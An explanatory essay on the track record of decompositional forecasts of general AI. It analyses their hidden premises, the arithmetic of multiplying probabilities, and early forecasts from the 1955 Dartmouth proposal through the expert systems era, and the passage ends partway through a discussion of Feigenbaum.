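# The track record of decompositional arguments in forecasting general AI

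## What a decompositional argument is and how to score one

In a decompositional argument, a forecaster lists what general AI would need (language, vision, planning and so on), judges that each item looks tractable, and concludes that general AI is near. General AI here means AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people can do. As of December 2026 there is no agreement that it has arrived, although AI systems now do many of the things on earlier forecasters' lists.

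Decompositional forecasts are as old as the field of AI. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, contained a list of parts, and later forecasters have worked from lists of jobs, exam scores and computing costs. This approach is appealing because forecasters can look up how well programs translate or what a chip costs, but they can't observe a machine that doesn't exist yet.

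In plain form the argument runs:

1. General AI consists of parts A, B, C and so on.
2. Each of these parts looks achievable by about year Y.
3. So general AI will arrive by about year Y.

The conclusion does not follow from the two lines above it. Something has to fill the gap, and forecasters seldom write down what.

### Four hidden premises

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, recommend identifying the unstated assumptions behind a prediction, including ones the predictor never consciously held, because these are usually what people really disagree about. A decompositional argument has four such assumptions.

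The *coverage premise* is that the list contains every part that the whole needs. A driver whose car won't start can check the battery, the fuel and the starter motor, find nothing wrong, and still be stuck. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people diagrams that sorted the causes of a car's failure to start into branches, including one for "all other problems", and found that people were "quite insensitive" to what the diagrams left out. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, investigated why people fail to move the full probability of removed branches to "all other". So a forecaster who ends a list with "and a few other things" has probably given those other things too little weight.

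The *proxy premise* is that the test or estimate a forecaster uses for a part measures that part. For example, a written test is a poor proxy for driving ability because a learner can get full marks on it and still be unable to park.

The *extension premise* is that early success on a part will continue to full performance. The premise can be false, since someone who learns five hundred words of Finnish in a month won't necessarily be fluent in a year.

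The *assembly premise* is that people can combine the finished parts with little extra work. This can be false even when each part works on its own. For example, four cooks may each perfect a dish for the same dinner, then find that they have to share one oven and can't cook all four dishes before the guests arrive.

### By ability, by task and by factor

Forecasters have cut general AI up in three different ways, and each leans on different premises.

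Decomposition by ability divides general AI into mental faculties such as language, vision, memory and planning. There is no agreed list of these faculties, so it is always doubtful whether a given list is complete. Even a complete set might not add up to general AI, because the faculties have to work together.

Decomposition by task divides general AI into jobs or tests, such as passing a law exam, writing a working program, or driving a truck. Tasks are useful because they have a clear pass mark. But most of these tests are designed for people, whose skill on the test tends to go with skill in the job. Forecasters who rely on the proxy premise assume that the same is true of machines, often without arguing for it.

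Decomposition by factor divides the problem into quantities that multiply. A typical example is

effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

where effective compute is the computation that goes into training a system, adjusted for gains in how efficiently algorithms use it. The multiplication is sound bookkeeping. To get a date out of it, though, the forecaster also needs to know how much effective compute general AI takes, and has to borrow that figure from somewhere, for instance from estimates of the computation in a human brain.

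### The arithmetic

Suppose that general AI has ten parts and that each has a 90% chance of being ready by 2040. If the parts are independent, the chance that all ten are ready is

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

or about 35%. If they stand or fall together, it is 90%. It could even be zero, if the ten 10% chances of failure never overlap, since between them they would then use up every possibility. "Each part is 90% likely" is therefore compatible with anything from 0 to 90% for the whole, and the forecaster has to argue for a view about how the parts depend on one another.

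The same applies to dates, because the whole is finished only when the last of the ten parts is. For the whole to have an even chance of being finished by a given date, each part needs about a 93% chance if the parts are independent. If the list omits an eleventh part with a 20% chance, the chance of the whole falls from 35% to 7% if all the parts are independent, and from 90% to at most 20% if the original ten succeed or fail together.

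People predictably overestimate the chance that a series of likely events will all happen. *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) describes an experiment in which subjects chose between two bets. The first was on drawing a red marble seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red. The second was on drawing a red marble once from a bag that was half red. Most subjects preferred the first bet, though it wins 48% of the time and the second wins 50%. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people start from the 90% and do not adjust far enough down. They add that a project that needs a long series of likely events therefore looks safer than it is. A forecaster who concludes that the whole is near because each of its ten parts looks tractable is reasoning like the subjects who bet on seven reds.

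### The opposite error

The same arithmetic can also make a forecast far too late. If ten parts each have a 50% chance and we multiply those chances as if they were independent, the whole has a chance of about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 40% chance that somebody finds one general method that delivers all ten parts, and that otherwise each part has a one-in-six chance by its own separate route. Each part still has a 50% chance (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6), but the whole now has a chance of just over 40%, some four hundred times the earlier answer.

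This worry is realistic because translation, summarising, answering questions and writing programs were largely separate research fields until training large language models on text brought progress in all of them at once.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) runs this risk openly. It forecasts AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, deployed at scale, which is a higher bar than general AI as defined above. The paper lists ten necessary events, including new algorithms, cheap robots, a vast expansion of chip factories and the absence of a derailing war. It estimates the probability of each event conditional on the earlier ones, from 16% for running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of a human worker to 95% for no derailing depression. The product of the ten estimates is 0.4%.

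Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They say theirs would be unfair if it overlooked parallel paths or used unconditional probabilities where conditional ones belong, and they deny making either error. Their estimates give some support to the second denial, because they assume much faster factory building and a higher risk of war in a world where AGI is on its way. Still, their ten probabilities have a geometric mean of about 58%, and reaching even 10% overall would require a mean of 79%. Moderate uncertainty about each of ten steps therefore produces near certainty about the total. The forecast runs to 2043 and is still unresolved.

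Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this pattern the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and gave Trump no better than even odds at each, which multiplies to under 2%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, puts part of the blame on a habit of giving middling probabilities: with enough stages, middling numbers drive any total towards zero. The deeper trouble, in the passage from Yudkowsky that Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that the formula

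P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

needs conditional probabilities. A Trump who had already won four stages was a stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind at the start. Likewise, if machines already converse and program as well as people, planning is probably less of an obstacle than it looked before they could. None of this makes the formula wrong. It makes the inputs hard to supply honestly.

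*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that people who argue that AI could arrive by many routes can make the opposite mistake, such as adding six 20% chances to get 120%. The chance that at least one of the six routes succeeds is 74% if they are independent and 20% if they all depend on the same breakthrough.

### Why forecasters recommend it anyway

Given all this, it may seem odd that people who study forecasting tend to favour decomposition. One reason goes back to the psychologist James Shanteau. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that whether experts judge well depends in part on the kind of task they face. His list of task properties, slightly reworded, is this:

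| Experts tend to judge well when | Experts tend to judge badly when |
|---|---|
| what they judge holds still | what they judge keeps changing |
| the decision is about things | the decision is about behaviour |
| experts agree on what they are looking at | experts disagree on it |
| the problem is fairly predictable | the problem is less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
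| the task repeats | the task is unique |
| feedback is available | feedback is unavailable |
| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is possible |
| the problem is decomposable | the problem is not decomposable |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, apply Shanteau's list to forecasts of when AI will arrive and find only one clear point in the forecasts' favour, which is that everyone expects errors. They advise moving the problem into the list's favourable left-hand column where possible, "for instance by decomposing the problem as much as possible". Yet they also call the Dartmouth research plan "well decomposed" and its predictions very wrong. Shanteau's entry on decomposability describes a property of the task, and listing a task's parts does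 not give it that property.

The experimental evidence is more mixed than the advice. For *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong (J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher, not the Stuart Armstrong of the AI papers) recruited 280 people through a newspaper at the University of Oregon and set them ten questions whose answers could be found in almanacs and fact books. A randomly chosen group estimated each quantity directly. The others estimated components, which the experimenters multiplied. The experimenters scored each of the 1,078 estimates by its error ratio, which is the estimate divided by the true value or the reverse, whichever is larger. A ratio of 1 is perfect, and a ratio of 10 means the estimate was wrong by a factor of ten.

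Six questions had answers in the millions or billions. Splitting the question into parts improved estimates on five of them. The typical error ratio fell from 93 to 1.9 for car accidents per year, and from 46 to 6.9 for the world's wheat harvest. Only the estimates of *TV Guide*'s circulation got worse. MacGregor and Armstrong report roughly a twenty-fold gain in accuracy across the six, but they subtracted one error ratio from the other. Dividing them gives a median gain closer to fourfold, which is still large.

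Splitting made the estimates worse on three of the four questions with small answers. For the number of Argentines who immigrate to the United States each year (2,800), the error ratio rose from 4.9 to 47, because the components were no easier to guess than the total and their errors did not cancel. The same paper's reanalysis of a 1988 study by MacGregor and others shows a similar pattern. Splitting lowered the median error ratio from 99 to 3 on six large, uncertain quantities, but raised it from 1.8 to 2.3 on five smaller ones, where people already roughly agreed.

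MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that decomposition has more limited value than earlier studies had suggested. It works when the target is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts do not tend to be in the same direction. Two components that are each 20% too high give a product that is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). MacGregor's later handbook chapter, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, repeats the warning about correlated errors. Such errors matter a good deal for AI, because a forecaster who is too optimistic about chip prices may well be too optimistic about algorithms.

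The almanac results seem to apply to some AI forecasts better than others. The computation needed to train an AI system is a huge, unfamiliar number, the sort where splitting helped. The number of years until general AI is a small number about which people are very unsure, so it looks more like the question about Argentine immigrants. Unlike any list of mental abilities, the almanac questions also had guaranteed coverage and assembly, because the number of people multiplied by pairs of shoes per person is by definition the total number of pairs.

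### Brooks on pieces and interfaces

In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that AI researchers had retreated into specialised subproblems in the hope that the pieces would one day fit together. He argued that human-level intelligence was "too complex and little understood" for anyone to divide it correctly yet, in a phrase that Jordanous quotes in a 2020 retrospective of the same title. Brooks added that even with the right pieces, nobody would know the right interfaces, meaning what each piece should pass to the others.

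Separate groups can each report success on their own piece of a problem while the difficulty remains in the interface between the pieces. Suppose a researcher builds a planning program and gives it the fact that a person can stand on a chair to reach some bananas. The program finds the plan, but the researcher has already done the hard part, which was to look at a cluttered room and work out that what matters is the chair and the fact that it will bear a person's weight. A vision group working separately has no reason to produce exactly that fact.

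Brooks proposed instead to build simple but complete robots that sense and act in the real world, and to add abilities layer by layer. That plan also rests on an extension premise. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, granted that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that a creature without concepts is limited in how far it can go.

Brooks's argument concerns coverage and assembly. It is a strong reason to distrust a list of parts drawn up in advance, but a weaker reason to think general AI is distant, because engineers may build a whole without ever identifying its parts. For example, those who train language models do not specify an interface between grammar and arithmetic.

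### Scoring a forecast

Hindsight distorts reviews of old predictions. It makes past errors look foolish, and it leads forecasters to misremember themselves as having been right. Armstrong and colleagues therefore advise considering only the prediction as its author wrote it at the time and ignoring later justifications and clarifications. For example, if a forecaster wrote that machines would translate Russian by 1970, the forecaster can't later say this meant only rough translation, nor can a critic insist that it meant literary translation. Where the wording is vague, Armstrong and Sotala suggest looking for the most reasonable testable version of the claim. Sometimes that version is not a forecast of general AI, and it would be unfair to score it as one.

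Each part and the whole should be scored separately as done by the stated date, done late, or not done. A single verdict of "wrong" would lump together different kinds of failure. If the parts arrived on time and general AI did not, the argument failed on coverage, proxy or assembly. If work on a part began well and then stalled, it failed on extension. If the parts came late but in quick succession from one method, the forecaster may have been right that they were achievable and wrong about how. If the date for the whole is still in the future, only the parts that have already fallen due can be scored.

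## The Dartmouth proposal and the forecasts of 1955 to 1973

On 31 August 1955, four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to run a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They were John McCarthy, who taught mathematics at Dartmouth; Marvin Minsky of Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester, who designed computers at IBM; and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had founded information theory. Their application, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), gives no date by which machines would match people, though it has a reputation as the field's first great overprediction.

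### What the proposal promised

McCarthy and colleagues started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe learning, and everything else that makes up intelligence, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. This is a claim about possibility, so it could be true even if the work took a thousand years. The group planned to look for ways to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. For the summer itself, they predicted only that ten well-chosen people working for two months could make "a significant advance" on "one or more of these problems".

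They then list seven topics:

1. *Automatic computers.* Existing machines may be too small to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but the main obstacle is that nobody can write programs that use them fully.
2. *Language.* Much of human thought may consist of manipulating words by rules, though nobody has stated this idea precisely or worked out examples.
3. *Neuron nets.* How can simulated nerve cells be arranged so that they form concepts? There are partial results.
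4. *The size of a calculation.* Trying every possible answer in order is inefficient, so researchers need a way to measure efficiency.
5. *Self-improvement.* A truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, and some schemes for this deserve study.
6. *Abstractions.* Someone should classify the kinds of abstraction and describe how a machine could form them from sensory data.
7. *Randomness and creativity.* Creative thinking may be competent thinking plus some well-guided randomness, a conjecture they call "clearly incomplete".

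The Dartmouth proposal's list mostly divides intelligence by ability, but McCarthy, Minsky, Rochester and Shannon never infer from it that general AI is near. In his individual statement, Rochester describes two ways to get originality out of a machine and admits that it is unclear "how many years or generations it would take".

The promise about the summer is therefore the only one to score, and the workshop didn't keep it. McCarthy explained why in 2006, in remarks that readers have attached to a reprint of his and his colleagues' proposal. The foundation gave half the money requested, and the participants came at different times and stuck to their own research. McCarthy also mentioned a hope for "a breakthrough towards human-level AI", which is bolder than anything in the proposal. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy,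 found other signs of this private optimism, including a later report that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

### The forecasts that followed

Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, made the first clear decompositional argument in November 1957, two years after the proposal. He made it in an address written with the computer scientist Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts. Simon listed what programs could already do. One had learned to tell a figure 0 from a letter A. Another, the Logic Theorist, found proofs in mathematical logic. Others designed small electric motors, played "a pretty fair game" of checkers and composed counterpoint in the style of Palestrina. Simon warned that successful examples were "still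 very few".

Simon used these programs and the speed of research to make four predictions for the next ten years, about chess, mathematics, music and psychology. He then made a broader prediction, without giving a number of years, that "in a visible future" machines would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

In a 1960 essay, Simon wrote the most quoted line of the period, that machines would be capable within twenty years of doing "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant general AI, because the same passage says that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. This doubt seems to go too far, because comparative advantage depends only on what each party is relatively best at. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary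 should still hire one, and people could likewise keep a comparative advantage over machines that beat them at everything. Simon introduced the famous claim with "technologically" and the one about jobs with "economically". The famous claim is therefore a forecast of what machines would be able to do by 1980, and it was wrong.

The context does show that Simon did not expect machines to have taken all the work by then. The economist Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that the essay's predictions about how people and machines would divide the work had held up "remarkably well".

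I. J. Good, a British mathematician and codebreaker, gave several dates for machine intelligence, and they changed over time. In 1959 Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" was 20 years away, multiplied or divided by 1½ (between 1972 and 1989). In 1962 Good wrote that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the cost, people could then probably build one with the intelligence of a baby, and for a small percentage more, a baby Newton. They would educate it and ask it to design a better machine, and science would advance rapidly. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. Nearly all the difficulty is in building the lizard-level machine, and the rest of the argument is an extension premise.

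In 1965 Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity, would more likely than not be built before 2000. In 1970 he estimated that it would arrive in 1994, plus or minus ten years. His expected wait had grown from 20 years in 1959 to 24 years in 1970.

Minsky said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within the lifetime of his contemporaries. In 1967 he made a firmer forecast, arguing from the separate abilities machines already had. They could play games, learn to play games, handle abstract mathematical problems and deal with expressions in ordinary language. He concluded that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm".

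| Forecast | What would happen | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Late (1997) |
| | A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Decades late |
| | A computer writes music that critics value | 1967 | Late, and partly a matter of taste |
| | Most theories in psychology are programs, or statements about programs | 1967 | Not done |
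| | Machines handle the whole range of human problems | "Visible future" | No date to score |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Not done by then |
| Good, 1962 | Machines take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 | Not done by then |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | 2000 | Not done by then |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Not done by then |
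| Minsky, 1961 | Machines "may" surpass us in general intelligence | Minsky's lifetime (to 2016) | Not done by then, but hedged |
| Minsky, 1967 | Few compartments of intellect remain outside the machine's realm | About 1997 | Not done by then |

The table omits a famous forecast attributed to Minsky because he probably never made it. In November 1970, *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years and would reach genius level a few months later. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time and later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. Darrach misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also described watching the robot hurry from office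 to office, but Bert Raphael, who worked on it, recalled that the team never demonstrated anything for him.

Minsky later claimed that he and McCarthy had believed at the time that an intelligent system was four to four hundred years away. The earliest source Muehlhauser could find for that remark dates from 1977, and it fits badly with what Minsky published in 1967. Historians should stop using the *Life* quotation, but the forecasts Minsky did make were still optimistic.

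Not everyone in the field agreed with them. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% expected machines of adult human intelligence to be more than fifty years away.

### Chess and the combinatorial explosion

Many early researchers thought chess was the best test case. According to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes, they believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual behavior". If so, building a champion chess program would be most of the work of building general AI.

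Computer chess advanced quickly at first. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos played legal chess on a six-by-six board and beat a weak player. A year later another program played two "passable amateur games" on a full board. Then progress stopped. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reports that a ten-year-old novice beat Newell and Simon's program in 35 moves in October 1960. By 1965 no program could play even good amateur chess.

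The reason was the *combinatorial explosion*. A typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves. Looking one move ahead for each side means checking some 900 positions. Looking five moves ahead for each side means checking

30^10 ≈ 590 trillion

and a machine that examined a million positions a second would need almost 19 years. Checkers is more forgiving, because captures are compulsory and there are fewer kinds of move, so a program could search deep enough to beat a former Connecticut champion. Success at checkers therefore gave little information about chess, and success at toy problems gave little about real ones.

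Researchers knew about the combinatorial explosion, which is the fourth topic on the Dartmouth list. Simon and Newell expected to control it with heuristics, or rules of thumb for choosing which branches a program should ignore. But as Dreyfus pointed out, every heuristic then available either discarded some good moves or left the search too big. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill, reviewing AI for the British government's research council, named the explosion as a main cause of the field's disappointments. The government then ended support for AI research in all but two universities.

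On 11 May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, the subject of Hoekenga's *Mind over Machine*. Simon acknowledged that he had been off by a factor of four, according to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, an encyclopedia note. He was less apologetic in a 1998 e-mail, preserved in Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), where he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and offered to make them again. That assessment was generous, since the chess forecast was for ten years and took forty to come true. The larger failure was the premise that chess could serve as a proxy for general intelligence. Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of positions very fast on special hardware, and it could do nothing except play chess.

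### Machine translation

Translation failed differently. The easy first step, a mechanical dictionary that converts a text piece by piece into another language, worked early, and many researchers thought a full system would soon follow. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on the problem, wrote that researchers had solved many problems "but just the simplest ones", while the "few" that remained were very hard. His best-known example was "The box was in the pen", in a story about a child looking for a toy box. To see that "pen" here means a playpen, a translator has to know that boxes don't fit inside writing pens, and no dictionary of the time contained that sort of fact.

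Over about ten years, five US government agencies spent some $16 million on machine translation research. They then asked a committee under John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, whether to continue. Pierce (1965), a draft of the committee's findings, defines machine translation as useful text produced "without recourse to human translation or editing". It concludes that no general scientific text had been translated this way and that no such translation was "in immediate prospect". Nelson (1967) reported this conclusion in *Science*. The final report of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, ALPAC (1966), recommended basic research on language and better machine aids for human translators.

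Hutchins writes in *ALPAC* (1996) that the committee's report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years and persuaded the public that machine translation was hopeless. The committee had said only, and correctly, that machine translation was not close. Computers now routinely translate scientific articles. The improvement came when researchers stopped writing grammar rules by hand and trained programs on large collections of translated text, first with statistical methods and later with neural networks.

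### Vision and Moravec's paradox

Papert (1966), in *The Summer Vision Project*, proposed that summer workers at MIT build "a significant part of a visual system". The task suited them partly because it split into sub-problems that they could tackle independently. Papert, a mathematician, hoped that the result would be "a real landmark" in pattern recognition. This was an ambitious goal for one summer, but it was not a forecast of general AI, or even of human-level vision. It was also more modest than the popular story that MIT researchers set a group of students to solve computer vision over a summer. Jayatilaka (2023), in *The summer vision project*, tells that story as a plan to solve most of the field's open problems in 1966.

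Forecasts for machines that read print are a better measure of the optimism because they had dates. In August 1957 one researcher promised, within about two years, a device that would read a whole page at a glance. In 1959 Bar-Hillel, by then a sceptic, passed on an estimate that a reliable reading machine was five years away. In 1963 Anthony Oettinger of Harvard expected machines to read only very uniform material, such as ordinary typescript, for the foreseeable future.

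Pattern recognition also mattered to the other parts. Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, two pioneers of the subject quoted by Dreyfus, suspected that without it the successes in problem solving would remain "isolated technical triumphs". A person who proves a theorem or runs a household first has to pick out what is relevant from a mass of sensation, but programmers did this for the early programs.

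*Moravec's paradox*, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, partly explains why so many able people thought seeing would be easy. As Armstrong and colleagues define it, high-level reasoning takes very little computation, while low-level skills of sensing and moving take a great deal. People find long division hard and recognising a cup easy, so they assume that recognising cups is the simpler job. But vision evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and people don't notice the processing it requires. Forecasters who ranked the parts of intelligence by how hard people find them therefore got the order roughly backwards.

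Simon partly anticipated this paradox. His 1960 essay, in a passage that Langlois quotes, lists the flexible use of the senses and hands, and of the legs "on rough terrain as well as smooth", among people's greatest remaining advantages. The paradox holds best for reasoning that somebody has already turned into symbols and rules, since the neural networks that now reason in ordinary language use enormous amounts of computation.

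### Critics at the time

Dreyfus found that work on game playing, problem solving and translation began with striking success and then met diminishing returns, and that pattern recognition followed the same course more slowly. He argued that people rely on three abilities that programs lacked. They notice things at the edge of attention, as when a chess player spots an undefended rook without checking every piece. They see what is essential to a problem. They can also leave a word's meaning vague until the context settles it, whereas a program that must fix the meanings of all the other words before it can fix any one of them faces a circular task.

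Dreyfus concluded from this that digital computers would do well at simple association and at formal tasks small enough to calculate exhaustively, but would make limited progress in complex formal domains such as chess. He considered everyday activity without fixed rules, his main example being natural language, "totally intractable" for them. He argued that researchers who placed all intelligent behaviour on one continuum were wrong, and that "the boundary is near".

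Papert (1968) ridiculed Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, singling out the claim that a computer-controlled arm could hardly move fast enough to play ping-pong. Muehlhauser, after reading the 1965 paper, thought Dreyfus was largely correct about the methods of the day and often misrepresented by opponents. On this reading, Dreyfus used "digital computer" loosely to mean a digital computer programmed in the style of the 1960s. Armstrong and colleagues are also impressed but think Dreyfus pushed good observations to extremes. The 1965 paper supports their view, since its summary says that the hard areas must await "computers of an entirely different sort". Digital computers now hold conversations in natural language, so Dreyfus was wrong about the machines, despite being right about the programs of the time.

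Dreyfus's most durable objection was to the extension premise. Two AI researchers had defined progress as displacement towards the ultimate goal, and Dreyfus answered that the first man to climb a tree could then claim progress towards the moon. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), Dreyfus credits Bar-Hillel with the name *first-step fallacy* for the mistake of treating limited early success as evidence that the same path leads all the way. The fallacy is real, but identifying it doesn't show that the path fails to reach the goal. Somebody who has learned to build small rockets, unlike somebody who has climbed a tree, may be on the way to the moon. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what lies between the first step and the last, which nobody knew in 1960. Dreyfus still held in 2012 that there was no reason to think AI was making progress towards its goal. That year, a neural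 network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the present era of AI.

Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth conjecture, qualified it heavily at a panel discussion in 1961. He said a computer can imitate any machine, but only if someone can describe that machine in exact detail, and nobody could do this for the brain. He added that efficient machines for recognising patterns or translating might need a new design in which single components "do not carry out simple, easily described functions". An engineer could say what a group of transistors did together, but not what any one of them was for. If Shannon was right, even a complete list of faculties would not tell an engineer what to build, which is a deeper objection to decomposition than saying that the list is missing an item. Brooks made a similar argument thirty years later.

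At the same discussion Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day, properly programmed, could read print faster than a person. Pierce, who later chaired the translation committee, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

In his 1976 essay "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned against naming parts of programs after the faculties programmers hoped to produce. He said that someone who labels a routine UNDERSTAND will soon believe that it understands something. He suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could persuade anyone that it understood. One of his examples was Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, which solved puzzles such as getting missionaries and cannibals across a river. This habit is dangerous for decompositional forecasters because they may count a faculty as achieved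 when a program only has a part named after it.

### How reasonable the plan was

Armstrong and colleagues argue that the Dartmouth plan was sensible for 1955. Its four organisers were as close to experts as anyone could be, and they had a record of reducing complicated problems to simple models and building working machines from them. Computers were already doing calculations that had needed highly skilled people, and nobody had a strong reason to think that parsing English would be harder. There were also grounds for caution, since philosophers had long stressed the subtlety of the mind and the IBM 701 had only 73,728 bits of memory. Anyone who expected such a machine to think had to assume that most of the brain's activity was waste. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the organisers needed only to show more humility.

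That is a fair defence, but the verdict that follows it, that the tasks "haven't been successfully completed even today", is harsh. The proposal never said that anyone would complete them in a summer, and what was true in 2014 no longer is. Computers now use language fluently. They solve many kinds of problem that only people could solve in 1955, including open problems in mathematics, which also removes most doubts about their originality. Neural networks form concepts from raw text and images. Self-improvement is only partial. AI systems write much of the code for their successors and do a growing share of the research, but people still direct the work.

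Engineers eventually succeeded by training large networks on huge amounts of data, rather than by describing language, abstraction and creativity one at a time and programming each description. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus distinguish two early schools of AI, one built on logic and symbols and the other on statistics and models of the brain. Most of the forecasts in this period came from the first school, although the second was responsible for most of the eventual success. Neuron nets were one of the seven topics on the Dartmouth list, but nobody in 1955 suggested that work on them might also solve most of the others.

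The founding conjecture has held up in a thin sense, since the billions of numbers inside a trained network are a precise description that a machine can run. But no person wrote that description, and researchers can read only fragments of it. In hindsight, the proposal's least accurate statement is in its first topic, where the four organisers judged that the major obstacle was writing programs, not the capacity of machines. A phone sold in 2015 was already about 2.9 million times faster than the IBM 704 that Minsky was betting on in 1961, and training a modern language model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks.

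## Expert systems, 1965 to 1990

After the disappointments of the early 1970s, many AI researchers turned from general problem solvers to programs that did one specialist's job, such as choosing an antibiotic. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, whom Muehlhauser quotes, said they did so because building general intelligent systems was "very hard". The new programs were called *expert systems*, and companies bought many of them in the 1980s. Hardly anyone promised general AI in print during this boom, although people who think AI always disappoints often count it as the second time that promise failed.

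### How an expert system works

An expert system has two main parts. The *knowledge base* holds what specialists know, mostly as if-then rules. The *inference engine* is a general program that applies those rules to the facts of a case. A programmer extends the system by adding rules, without changing the engine.

In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) used the term "middle road" for programs that combine ready-made tactics with knowledge that experts have put into words. "High-road" programs took very small reasoning steps and were usually too slow for real problems.

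MYCIN, which a Stanford group built in the 1970s, advised physicians on treating infections. Here are three made-up rules in its style:

1. If the spinal fluid contains many white blood cells, then the patient has meningitis (0.8).
2. If the patient has meningitis, and the symptoms began at least a week before admission, and no bacteria are visible in the spinal fluid, then the cause is tuberculosis (0.5).
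3. If the cause is tuberculosis, then prescribe drugs against tuberculosis.

The numbers are *certainty factors*, which express how strongly the specialist thinks the evidence supports the conclusion.

MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. It needs a prescription, and rule 3 would supply one if the cause were tuberculosis. Rule 2 could establish that, but only if the patient has meningitis, which is the business of rule 1. No rule gives the white cell count, so the program asks the physician. If the count is high and the other conditions hold, the certainty of meningitis is 0.8 and the certainty of tuberculosis is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Suppose another rule, about recent contact with a tuberculosis patient, supports the same conclusion at 0.3. MYCIN combines the two:

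0.4 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.58

A physician who doubts the advice can ask for the rules behind it.

Other systems reasoned forward from the facts they were given. R1, which planned the assembly of computers, started from the customer's order and kept applying whichever rule fitted the current plan until no rule fitted.

### From one domain to intelligence in general

These programs suggest an obvious decompositional argument: expertise divides into domains such as chemistry, medicine and tax law, and programmers can encode any one domain in a manageable number of rules, so they can build up intelligence domain by domain.

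Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, is the person most likely to have made this argument. In 1965 he and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg began work on Dendral, a program that deduced the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For one compound, C20H43N, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 possible structures. Rules about chemical bonds cut these to 14.7 million, and two further kinds of chemical knowledge cut them to about 1.07 million. Rules for reading one more type of measurement left a single structure. In this domain, using facts that chemists already knew avoided the combinatorial explosion that had defeated early chess programs.

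Feigenbaum drew a modest conclusion at first. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), he described the "knowledge engineer" as someone who applies AI to difficult practical problems that need experts' knowledge. He claimed that AI had achieved expert-level performance in scientific and medical inference.

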